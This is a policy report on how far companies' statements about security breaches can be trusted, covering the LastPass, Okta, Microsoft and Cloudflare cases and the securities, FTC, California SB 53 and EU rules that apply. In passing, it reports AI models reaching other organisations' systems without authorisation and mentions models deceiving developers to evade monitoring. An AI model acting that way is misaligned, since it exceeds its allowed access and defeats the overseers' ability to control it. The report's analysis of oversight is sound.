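LastPass has continued to stress that the stolen passwords are encrypted, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read them. This offers limited reassurance, because a thief with a copy of a vault can try millions of master passwords on their own computer, where neither LastPass nor a regulator would see it.

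### Okta's 134 customers

In autumn 2023, an intruder used a stolen password to get into the customer support system of Okta, which runs login systems for other companies. Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury, told customers who had not heard from the company that there was "no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets" (Bradbury, 2023, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*). Two weeks later, Bradbury wrote that Okta had "finalized" its investigation and that the intruder had accessed files associated with 134 customers, less than 1% of its customers (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*).

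On 29 November Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded a list of the people who used its support system. KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site, reports that the list left out only customers in certain government environments and those of one Okta product, who had separate support systems. For nearly 97% of the people on the list, the only contact details exposed were a name and an email address. Criminals could still use the list, because many of the people on it managed their employers' logins and would be good targets for fraudulent emails.

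The intruder had produced the list by running a report on 28 September. According to Duo's *Okta Says Breach Affected All Support Customers*, Okta found its mistake when it reran the report and noticed that the file sizes did not match.

Okta had already made a similar mistake in the same investigation. Its support system logged one kind of event when someone opened a file from a support case and another when someone went straight to the Files tab. The investigators looked only for the first kind, so they missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days. They found the downloads after BeyondTrust, a customer, gave them an IP address the intruder had used. Bradbury disclosed this on 3 November, and a cautious reader could have taken the disclosure as a warning that the count might grow again.

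The figure of 134 may still be correct, because it counted customers whose support files the intruder had accessed, and the later discovery concerned a list of contacts. Even the October statement is true if read narrowly, since a name and email address are neither an "Okta environment" nor a support ticket, but most customers probably took it to mean that the intruder had nothing of theirs.

Okta seems to have told customers about the list without much prompting. It wrote to them on 28 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Okta Says Hackers Stole Data for All Customer Support Users* (2023). CRN's *Okta Reveals Broader Impact From Support System Breach* says the public announcement followed a Bloomberg report that day, so press coverage may have brought the announcement forward by a few hours.

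Okta's revised account has held up better than its first. The company later said that Stroz Friedberg, an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had already described. Okta offered the firm's report to its customers and partners, so many people with reason to be unhappy with the company could check it for mistakes.

### Microsoft's explanation for a stolen key

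The third case is the 2023 intrusion for which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before Congress. Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login passes and read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. Customers wanted to know how the hackers had got the key.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) reported that a system had crashed in April 2021 and that the snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, had wrongly included the key. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft said it had corrected three faults along this route. It said its technical investigation "has concluded", but acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft and called this route "the most probable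 mechanism".

The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US government panel, learned that Microsoft had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key and had only worked out that such a leak was technically possible. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the post was wrong. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans for a correction. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

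LastPass and Okta appear to have believed their statements when they made them, and Microsoft may have too. But Microsoft left its explanation uncorrected for months after it knew the explanation was wrong. Its investigators were working through 46 hypotheses, and the company may have hoped to find the correct explanation before updating its statement. It could still have added a sentence in the meantime saying it had not found the crash dump.

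Microsoft also worded the correction gently, presenting it as based on "what we have learned since September 6, 2023". That is accurate but leaves out that Microsoft had learned the main point soon after that date.

Microsoft's start date for the email intrusion, 15 May 2023, may have a similar weakness. The Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, because the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. The US State Department raised the alarm on 16 June, so such logs would have gone back only to about mid-May.

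### Cloudflare's account of its intruder

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, was one of the Okta customers the hackers targeted. On 23 November 2023 it discovered an intruder on the server that held its internal wiki and bug reports, and three days later it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. On 1 February 2024, the day after CrowdStrike finished, Cloudflare published *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, which told customers that the intrusion had affected none of their data or systems.

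Cloudflare also reported that the intruder had opened 36 of about two million bug reports and other tickets, 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 120 of 11,904 code repositories. The intruder had packaged 76 of those repositories for download. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the copies had left its systems, so it treated them as stolen. It also replaced more than 5,000 passwords and keys in case its logs were incomplete.

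Cloudflare also admitted that the intruder got in with credentials stolen from Okta, four of which Cloudflare had failed to replace because it wrongly thought they were unused.

Prince and colleagues write that CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. No later disclosure appears to have contradicted their account, but a published report from CrowdStrike would be stronger support.

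The Record reports that Cloudflare said in October 2023, after the theft at Okta, that an investigation had found no effect on its customers' information or systems. That was apparently true, but the thieves still had four working credentials and used them the next month. LastPass's August statement had the same weakness, because the stolen source code was most valuable for what it helped the thief reach next. Design details from an AI developer's staff forum could help a thief in the same way, for instance by showing where the company keeps its weights.

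### What separated the accounts

The table compares the most confident early statement from each company.

| | LastPass, 15 Sept 2022 | Okta, 3 Nov 2023 | Microsoft, 6 Sept 2023 | Cloudflare, 1 Feb 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said its investigation was finished | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Named an outside firm that had investigated | Mandiant | No | No | CrowdStrike |
| Covered everything the intruder could reach | No, it missed the backups | No, it missed the list of users | No, the theft of other keys remained possible | Apparently, with a list of systems the intruder did not reach |
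| Admitted a gap in its evidence | How the intruder got in | Downloads it had missed at first | No logs of the theft | Whether the 76 repositories had left |
| Later correction | On the same page | In a new post | On the same page | None known |

All four companies said they had finished investigating, so readers could not have used that claim to tell which accounts would hold up. An investigation can count as finished once the investigators have answered the questions they set themselves. LastPass's investigators had asked what happened in the development system, and Okta's had asked whose files the intruder opened.

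Hiring an outside firm didn't guarantee an accurate statement either. LastPass hired Mandiant, which may have done good work on the intrusion it was asked to examine. A company that cites an outside review should therefore say which systems and dates the reviewers covered. METR's review of the Hugging Face incident was easier to judge because readers could learn that it left out most of the period in question.

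Cloudflare's statement differed most in how it handled uncertainty. Cloudflare could not establish whether the code had left its systems, so it assumed that it had. Microsoft admitted that logs were missing, a gap at least as large, but still gave a plausible account of what had happened. A reader who took the sentence about the logs seriously would have treated everything before it as a guess.

Cloudflare also had more time, since it published ten weeks after finding the intruder, while LastPass first wrote to its customers after two weeks. LastPass had good reason not to wait, because people whose passwords may be at risk need an early warning. But it could have said in August that it was still checking whether the stolen code would help someone reach the backups.

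LastPass and Microsoft deserve some credit for leaving their old statements on the page, with dates, beside the corrections, so that anyone can compare them. A spokesperson's comment to a newspaper has no such page. If OpenAI learned that something it told the New York Times in 2024 was wrong, it would have no obvious place to correct it, and readers might never find out.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

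This section covers these companies because their statements were well documented, and three of them are well known because their statements changed. Axios put Okta's reversal in a headline, *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023). News outlets are unlikely to run a headline when a company's first estimate is still correct, so these cases may overrepresent statements that changed.

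If people remember reversed statements more often than those that held up, they can badly overestimate how often companies' first statements about breaches are wrong. Suppose companies make 1,000 such statements and later have to reverse 50. If people remember 80% of the reversed statements and 2% of the rest, they will remember 40 that were wrong and 19 that held up. About two thirds of the statements they recall were wrong, although the true share was 5%. These numbers are invented, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

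To measure how often companies' first statements about breaches hold up, researchers would have to collect every such statement from a defined group, such as all the breaches reported to one regulator in a year, and follow each for several years. They would also need to separate corrections that raised the reported size of a breach from those that lowered it. Even then, they would count a false denial as accurate if nobody discovered the truth.

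Mistaken denials by AI developers may be especially likely to go undiscovered. The State Department noticed the hackers in its Microsoft email by using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. Okta's customers reported suspicious activity before the company had found the intruder. If someone steals model weights or research secrets, there may be no customer to notice, so a mistaken denial could stand for much longer.

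## Legal penalties and outside checks on what companies say

A mistaken denial that model weights were stolen might go uncorrected for years, so outsiders need some reason to believe a denial when a company makes it. One good reason is that lying would be expensive. If the fine for a false statement is $1 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected cost of lying is $100,000, which a large AI developer would barely notice. If the same lie could bring billions of dollars in shareholder claims, the company's lawyers will probably want proof before anyone publishes the denial. The same denial can therefore deserve more trust in a share prospectus than in a newspaper.

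### Statements to investors

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The rule covers private companies too, and it can apply to statements made outside formal filings. When the SEC, the US financial regulator, charged the blood-testing company Theranos in 2018, it relied partly on press articles that Theranos had shown to investors. A false reply to a newspaper could in principle make OpenAI liable under the rule, but someone would have to prove that the company knew the reply was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

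The rule also covers half-truths, but not silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake. He tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. A company therefore doesn't break this rule by ignoring a question about stolen research, but it may break it by answering with a misleading sentence about customers.

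Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter and applies to the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Buyers can recover losses if that document was materially false or misleading when it took effect, without having to show that the company knew. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question what the company wants to say.

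Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If the price fell to $60 because a statement in the filing turned out to be false, buyers could claim $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total if all of them lost that much. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else had caused the fall.

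EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in the filing that it put off the main training of a new model to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of model weights. Anthropic implicitly concedes that it wanted better safeguards than it had, but it does not concede that anyone stole anything or promise that the new safeguards are good enough. Still, many employees would know if the delay never happened, and the delay is evidence against Will DePue's view that AI companies can't give up speed for security. A court might decide that a delay of just over a month was too short to matter to investors.

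About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages are warnings, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic told investors that misaligned behaviour could result in "models operating outside of our intended controls". Warnings like this protect a company if the harm has not yet happened, but "could" may mislead investors if it has. Anthropic had publicly reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so investors would have trouble claiming that it had hidden them.

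Section 11 does little for buyers when a document is accurate but has the wrong emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and a judge would probably see that as a disagreement about tone. Section 11 also doesn't apply to replies that a company gives only to the press. OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so it has no S-1 yet. If it files one, readers can compare its description of its security with what its spokespeople have told reporters since 2024.

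### Four companies that minimised a breach

In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies over what they had told investors about intrusions connected with the SolarWinds attack. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2024) reproduces the agency's announcement in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*.

| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew | Fine |
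|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Intrusions were a hypothetical risk | It had suffered two, and hackers had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | The hacker accessed a "limited number" of its emails | The hacker had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Intrusions were a risk, in generic terms | It had suffered one | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | It had been attacked and had lost some code | What kind of code the hacker took, and how many encrypted credentials the hacker reached | $990,000 |

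Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* divides the charges into two kinds. Unisys and Check Point kept using general warnings after an intrusion, while Avaya and Mimecast described theirs but left out details.

Avaya's case is the most useful for interpreting an AI developer's replies because Avaya's statement, that the hacker had read some emails, was true. In the Bronston case, a literally true answer was enough to defeat a perjury charge, but the SEC found Avaya's statement misleading because it left out the files. A company would take a similar risk if it told investors that hackers took no customer data when it knew they had taken valuable research.

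The SEC said each of the four companies had "negligently minimized" its incident, but did not accuse them of lying on purpose, according to Password Protected's *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures* (2024). Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that the agency thought the breaches mattered to investors because all four sold information technology to large companies and governments, and customers might leave a supplier that had been hacked. That reasoning would apply well to an AI developer.

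No court tested the SEC's view, though. The companies paid without admitting or denying the findings, as Miller Nash's *Cybersecurity Transparency Under Fire* notes. The fines were small, and the largest, paid by Unisys, was about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the cases relied on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*.

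Within three months, after a change of president, Peirce and Uyeda were a majority of the commission's three remaining members. In November 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds itself, but said this did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. A company that plays down a breach probably has less to fear from the SEC now than in 2024. Shareholders can still sue, and SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a lawsuit brought by its shareholders.

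### Why vague assurances are safe

The SolarWinds case also involved puffery, the legal term for praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. SolarWinds had said in press releases, blog posts and podcasts that it took security seriously. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the SEC's claims about those remarks as puffery. But he allowed the fraud claim about a page on the company's website, which said that SolarWinds gave staff only the access they needed. The SEC alleged that the company had routinely handed out administrator rights. The SEC dropped the case before a trial settled whether the page was false.

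By this standard, OpenAI's statement that it invests heavily in security and Microsoft's that customers come first are almost certainly puffery. OpenAI's statement that its shared code repository does not contain model weights is not puffery, because it is either true or false. A careful lawyer will therefore prefer a vague statement to a specific one, even if the company believes the specific one is true, because it might turn out to be wrong. Companies deserve more credit for specific statements because they take on this legal risk.

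Bourgeois's statement that OpenAI disagreed with Aschenbrenner's "characterizations" of its security is closer to an opinion than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about Section 11, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out something important about how they formed it. A company that wrote "we believe our weights are secure" in a prospectus, without disclosing that it hadn't tested its defences, could therefore be liable.

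### Statements to customers

The FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It must show that a statement would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, but it doesn't need to prove intent. In 2020 it accused Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption for video meetings while holding keys that would have let the company see them. Zoom settled without paying a fine, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order instead, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for breaking such an order.

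The ban covers false assurances that customers' data is safe, and probably also covers false claims about a product's safeguards. It is much less useful when a company misdescribes a theft of research secrets, because few people consider such thefts when choosing a chatbot.

In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had demanded information from both companies. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Axios reported later that month that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. Receiving such a demand doesn't mean a company has been accused of wrongdoing. A company can ignore a reporter, but it has to answer the FTC or fight the demand in court, and knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime. The public may never see the answers,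 because the FTC generally keeps them confidential while it investigates.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the closest thing to a law on how AI developers describe their own safety. It took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they stop insiders and outsiders from copying unreleased model weights.

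The law bans all covered developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A second ban prohibits larger developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. If a company's framework says that two people must approve every copy of the weights, and a spokesperson repeats this to a newspaper after the company has quietly abandoned the practice, the statement should fall under the second ban. A false statement about customer data or a stolen training method would usually fall under neither.

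A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. A spokesperson who repeats what the security team said that morning is probably covered. But if employees had warned executives in writing that the claim was wrong, as two OpenAI employees reportedly did about monitoring, the company would find it harder to call the statement reasonable.

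The penalty is weak. Only the state's attorney general can sue, only the larger developers face fines, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million in the same late amendments that added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Assembly analysis. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue over nine months at $33.2 billion, or $1 million about every 12 minutes. A public finding that a company had lied about its safety might well hurt it more than the fine.

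Punishing false statements may also encourage companies to say less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader argues that banning false statements does more good than harm as long as developers must also say something detailed, and thinks SB 53 probably requires this. The law lets a company cut trade secrets and security details from its published framework, but the company must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. No similar requirement applies when a spokesperson declines to comment.

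The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. It also may not bind them by contract to keep quiet, as some former OpenAI staff said the company's exit agreements did. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. In most retaliation disputes outsiders can only guess whether that is true, but here the company would have to produce its records. The law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

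The incident reports required by California's SB 53 leave out most of what employees have warned about. A developer must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Theft of model weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a company could file one and say nothing in public. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not have covered OpenAI's wiki and Hugging Face incidents. He is mostly right, although SB 53 does cover some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

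### Reporting in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. Nolan gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases, but those numbers come from the European code that OpenAI has signed. Article 55 itself requires only that companies report "without undue delay". The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt.

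The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The same limit applies to fines for giving misleading information in response to a formal request.

A developer that hid a theft of its weights from the AI Office would therefore risk much more than one that hid it from California. But the duty concerns incidents, so a developer need not report an employee's complaint that hundreds of engineers could copy the weights if nobody did. A theft of research secrets may not count either, unless it is also a serious breach of the model's security. Reports go to officials, and Constantin writes that OpenAI said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world, so regulators may know things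 that the company's public replies leave out.

### What outside checks can confirm

| Check | Claim it could confirm | Who sets the scope | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security certificate | The company applies certain controls to certain systems | The company | The company, which usually shares the full report only in confidence |
| Penetration test | Hired testers did or did not get in by the routes they tried | The company | The company |
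| Auditor with full access | How many people could copy the weights, and whether the logs are complete | The contract, or a regulator's order | Whoever the contract or order names |
| Court filing | Which specific allegations the company denies | The accuser and the judge | Public, unless the judge seals it |
| Auditor under the 2026 White House accord | Whether a company's controls on its models work | Mostly the company | Not settled; a board committee receives the report |

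Companies often cite security certificates. The most common in America, SOC 2, is a report by accountants on whether a company's controls meet a set of general criteria, and the better version covers a period of months. The company chooses which systems the accountants examine, usually the ones that hold customers' data, because customers ask for the report. The report may therefore support a statement that business customers' files are well protected without covering the computers where researchers train the next model. It also doesn't guarantee that the systems it covers are secure. Okta held certificates of this kind when an intruder got into its support system in 2023.

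A penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in, shows that the weights were not safe if the testers manage to copy them. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the weights were safe, because the testers may have lacked time or the company may have told them to leave some systems alone. A company that cites a test should say what the testers were trying to reach, how long they had, and whether they started with an employee's account. Saunders's claim was about employees, so a test that began outside the company would barely address it.

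An auditor with full access could settle far more questions, but may still miss a serious problem. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC, which assessed Facebook's privacy controls under an FTC order, reported that the controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that time Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC published only a redacted version of PwC's report. Facebook had also chosen and paid PwC. METR's limited review of the Hugging Face incident had a similar weakness, since OpenAI set the review's terms.

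Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company that must answer a complaint generally admits any factual allegation it doesn't deny, which isn't true of its replies to newspapers. A general statement about its strong record is therefore not enough. The company can say it lacks the information to respond, which counts as a denial, but it isn't supposed to say this about something it can easily look up. Most security disputes settle or end before the company has to answer, and Baig's suit against Meta had not reached that stage.

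### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they stay within bounds. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent directors receive the reports. The accord created no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

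*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force told the companies in October to report incidents. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for them to finish.

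If one of these auditors had been at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 with full access, they could have checked whether monitors were running on the tests that two employees were worried about. But the accord is about what models do. As Mascellino describes it, an auditor could complete the work without counting the people who can download the weights, and nothing obliges a company to publish the findings. Anthropic may go somewhat further, since Mowshowitz reads its filing as accepting outside evaluators who work inside the company, regardless of what its rivals do.

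A company that advertises its audit also takes on a legal risk. If it tells customers that an independent auditor checked its safeguards when the auditor only read a policy document, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

### Rewriting an assurance so that an auditor can test it

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company, answers its former engineer with this sentence: "We take the security of our models extremely seriously and strictly limit access to them." A judge would probably call the first half puffery, and "strictly" could describe 5 people or 500. Larkfield could instead publish this:

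> On 1 December 2026, 14 people could copy the full weights of our unreleased models, and each needed a second person's approval to do it. From June to November, our logs recorded 200 copies, each with an approval. An outside auditor with access to every system that holds the weights will publish its findings on this statement by 31 January.

| Part of the statement | How an auditor could test it |
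|---|---|
| 14 people could copy the weights | List everyone with access to each system that holds them, including backups, and add any administrators who could give themselves access |
| Nobody could do it alone | Take an ordinary account from the list and try |
| The logs recorded 200 copies | Compare the logs with separate records of large data transfers, in case some copies never reached the logs |
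| Each copy had an approval | Match every copy to its approval |

The auditor should check all 200 copies, not a sample. A random sample of 60 is fine for finding general sloppiness, because if ten copies had no approval, the chance of missing all ten would be about 2.6%. But if only one had no approval, because an engineer stole the weights once, the chance of missing it would be 70%.

Larkfield would still not have shown that it could stop an intelligence service, which might bribe two of the 14 or break into the system that grants approvals. Nor would it have answered the engineer's claim about March, because its figures start in June. But it would have made a statement that a court could find false and that would tell a spy very little. If the number 14 seemed too helpful to a spy, Larkfield could write "fewer than 20", which the auditor could test just as well.
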